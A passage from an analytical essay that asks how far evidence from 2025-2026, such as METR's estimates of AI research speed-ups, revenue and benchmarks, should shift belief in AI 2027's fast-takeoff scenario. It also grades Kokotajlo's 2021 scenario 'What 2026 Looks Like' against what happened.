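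The rise in revenue raises belief in a fast takeoff by only three points, because believers and skeptics both expected it. The research speed-up raises it by 33 points, because a speed-up is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as it is otherwise. Missing an easy prediction also shifts belief more than meeting it does, so a disappointing year for revenue would have lowered belief by eight points.

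The last row assumes that the report detects a real speed-up 90% of the time but also finds one 30% of the time when there is none. That error rate removes most of the report's effect on belief. Someone who counted a second report based on the same company's data as independent would raise their belief to 49%, although they might have learned nothing new. The authors' November forecasts carry this risk because several of them depend on information from Anthropic.

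How much a result should change someone's mind also depends on what they expected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi made this point as part of a complaint about the November forecasts. Someone who already believed Anthropic's own account of its progress had little reason to change their forecast after METR's report.

### Which evidence should count most?

Measurements of how much AI speeds up research should count most, because they test the feedback loop that a takeoff requires. METR's estimates suggest that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The joint article says only that research will not accelerate "dramatically" before strong AGI, without giving a number, so it is unclear how much this should surprise people who don't expect a takeoff. If a speed-up of 1.7 is compatible with that prediction, the ratio of four in the example is too high.

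It also matters which parts of research AI can do. In his comments on Newman's essay, Lifland wrote that everyone agrees that fully automating AI research takes more than coding. They disagree about whether an AI that can do all the coding would soon learn the rest, or could help build one that does. If AI began to choose better experiments than human researchers do, that would be much stronger evidence of a fast takeoff than if it wrote even more of the code. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still mostly assists them.

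Success on real work should count for more than benchmark scores, because the two groups disagree about how far apart AI's performance is on benchmarks and on real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, however well AI does on benchmarks. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The agents of 2025 clearly didn't meet that standard. Those of 2026 came closer, but OpenAI's and Google's data on real tasks suggest that they still needed considerable supervision.

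Revenue should count for less. Still, weak revenue would have been a bad sign for the scenario, so one of Newman's readers went too far in claiming that revenue growth had nothing to do with the accuracy of AI 2027. Strong revenue is also useful evidence about when AI will be able to do particular jobs, even if it doesn't show what will happen once AI can do AI research.

Spending and computing power are among the weakest evidence about a fast takeoff, because a forecast can get both right and still be badly wrong about AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading quoted Scott Alexander on two older forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both were close on spending and computing power, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient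 at the second.

No evidence from these two years directly tests the end of the scenario. Lifland pointed out that Newman's list of open questions left out how quickly AI would improve after it had fully automated AI research, and how far beyond human ability it could go.

### Late or wrong?

A scenario that unfolds later than predicted but is otherwise right needs a different correction from one that is wrong about which events happen and in what order.

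| Pattern | Test | Closest example by December 2026 | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | Successive milestones are late by the same number of months | AI's effect on research in 2025, by the authors' estimate | Move all later dates by that number |
| Growing delay | Each milestone is later than the one before | The 80% time horizon, compared with the central run | Stretch the schedule, and check whether the pace is still falling |
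| Events out of order | An event happens before something that should have led to it | Serious safety incidents and training pauses before the superhuman coder | Reconsider the causes |
| Events that never come | The event is still missing after twice the expected time | Too early to tell, but China's central AI zone is a candidate | Remove the event and whatever depends on it |

At least two milestones are needed to tell a constant delay from a growing one. If an event predicted for 6 months after publication happens 3 months late, an event predicted for 18 months should happen at 21 months if the delay stays constant, but at 27 months if progress continues at two-thirds of the predicted pace.

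Delays can also shrink. Models reached AI 2027's first OSWorld forecast up to six months late, but by April 2026 they were within half a point of the second, which was due at the end of March. This is weak evidence because OSWorld's tasks changed, but the delay doesn't seem to be growing.

Each predicted event needs a deadline, because otherwise a missing one could always be called late. AI 2027 has China creating a zone to concentrate its chips in mid-2026, about 15 months after the scenario was published. At half the scenario's pace, the zone would appear around October 2027, so it should count as a miss if there is still no sign of it then. That miss would matter more than the absence of a predicted protest march, because the scenario's later race with China depends partly on China concentrating its chips.

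The most important question about the order of events is how capable AI must be before it greatly speeds up research. In AI 2027, the large speed-up comes with Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human research engineers. Anthropic may have had a similar speed-up in autumn 2026, when models could still complete only much shorter tasks than AI 2027's forecasting model had implied. If both measurements are right, less capable AI can speed up research more than AI 2027 assumed, which makes a fast takeoff more likely. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high.

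### An earlier scenario

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" allows a longer test, because he published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the period it covers is almost over. He wrote it in much the same way as AI 2027.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scored the chapters on 2022 to 2024. It rated 7 of the 9 predictions for 2022 completely right, along with 5 of the 10 for 2023 and 7 of the 16 for 2024. Of all 35 predictions, 7 were completely wrong, 5 of them for 2024. The exact figures don't mean much, because the grader spent only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and changed several scores after consulting Lifland. The grader thought that the technical predictions had done better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

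Collier (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo about the whole scenario in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines that interview with the earlier scoring and the list of errors in Astral Codex Ten.

| Prediction in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| In 2023, AI revenue is high enough to recover training costs within about a year | Happened |
| Models write notes to themselves and work in "bureaucracies" that check one another's answers | Happened, as reasoning models and groups of agents |
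| In 2025, agents use computers, browse the web and work for long periods | Happened |
| In 2026, the age of the AI assistant begins | Happened, in Kokotajlo's and Collier's view |
| In 2026, hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low, according to Kokotajlo, who puts the number in the billions |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | Happened in late 2022 |
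| AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2025, and agents develop from such games | An AI played well in 2022, but agents developed differently |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open | Did not happen |
| Excitement about AI begins to fade in 2024 | Did not happen |
| AI propaganda becomes a major force | Apparently much less than predicted |
| The internet splits into separate systems for different political groups | Did not happen |

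Collier asked how much this record should increase her trust in Kokotajlo's forecasts, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He explained that AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological change. The 2021 scenario went from programs that predict text to programs that write it, then to models that reason in text, and then to agents. AI 2027 adds large organisations of AI agents, models that learn continuously, new designs for AI and an intelligence explosion.

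The record of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is good evidence that he can work out where existing technology will lead. It should make readers take AI 2027's account of 2025 and 2026 more seriously, but both test the same skill, and the 2021 scenario includes no takeoff. It is also only one scenario, and people might have paid less attention to it if it had been wrong.

His mistake about games is especially relevant to 2027. He expected companies to create agents by training language models to play games. They trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research instead, but agents still arrived in the year he predicted. His error about the method had little effect on that forecast, because several methods could have produced agents. A similar error would matter more for the forecast of a fast takeoff, because it depends on a single process. AI research would have to speed itself up enough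 to overcome every bottleneck within about a year.
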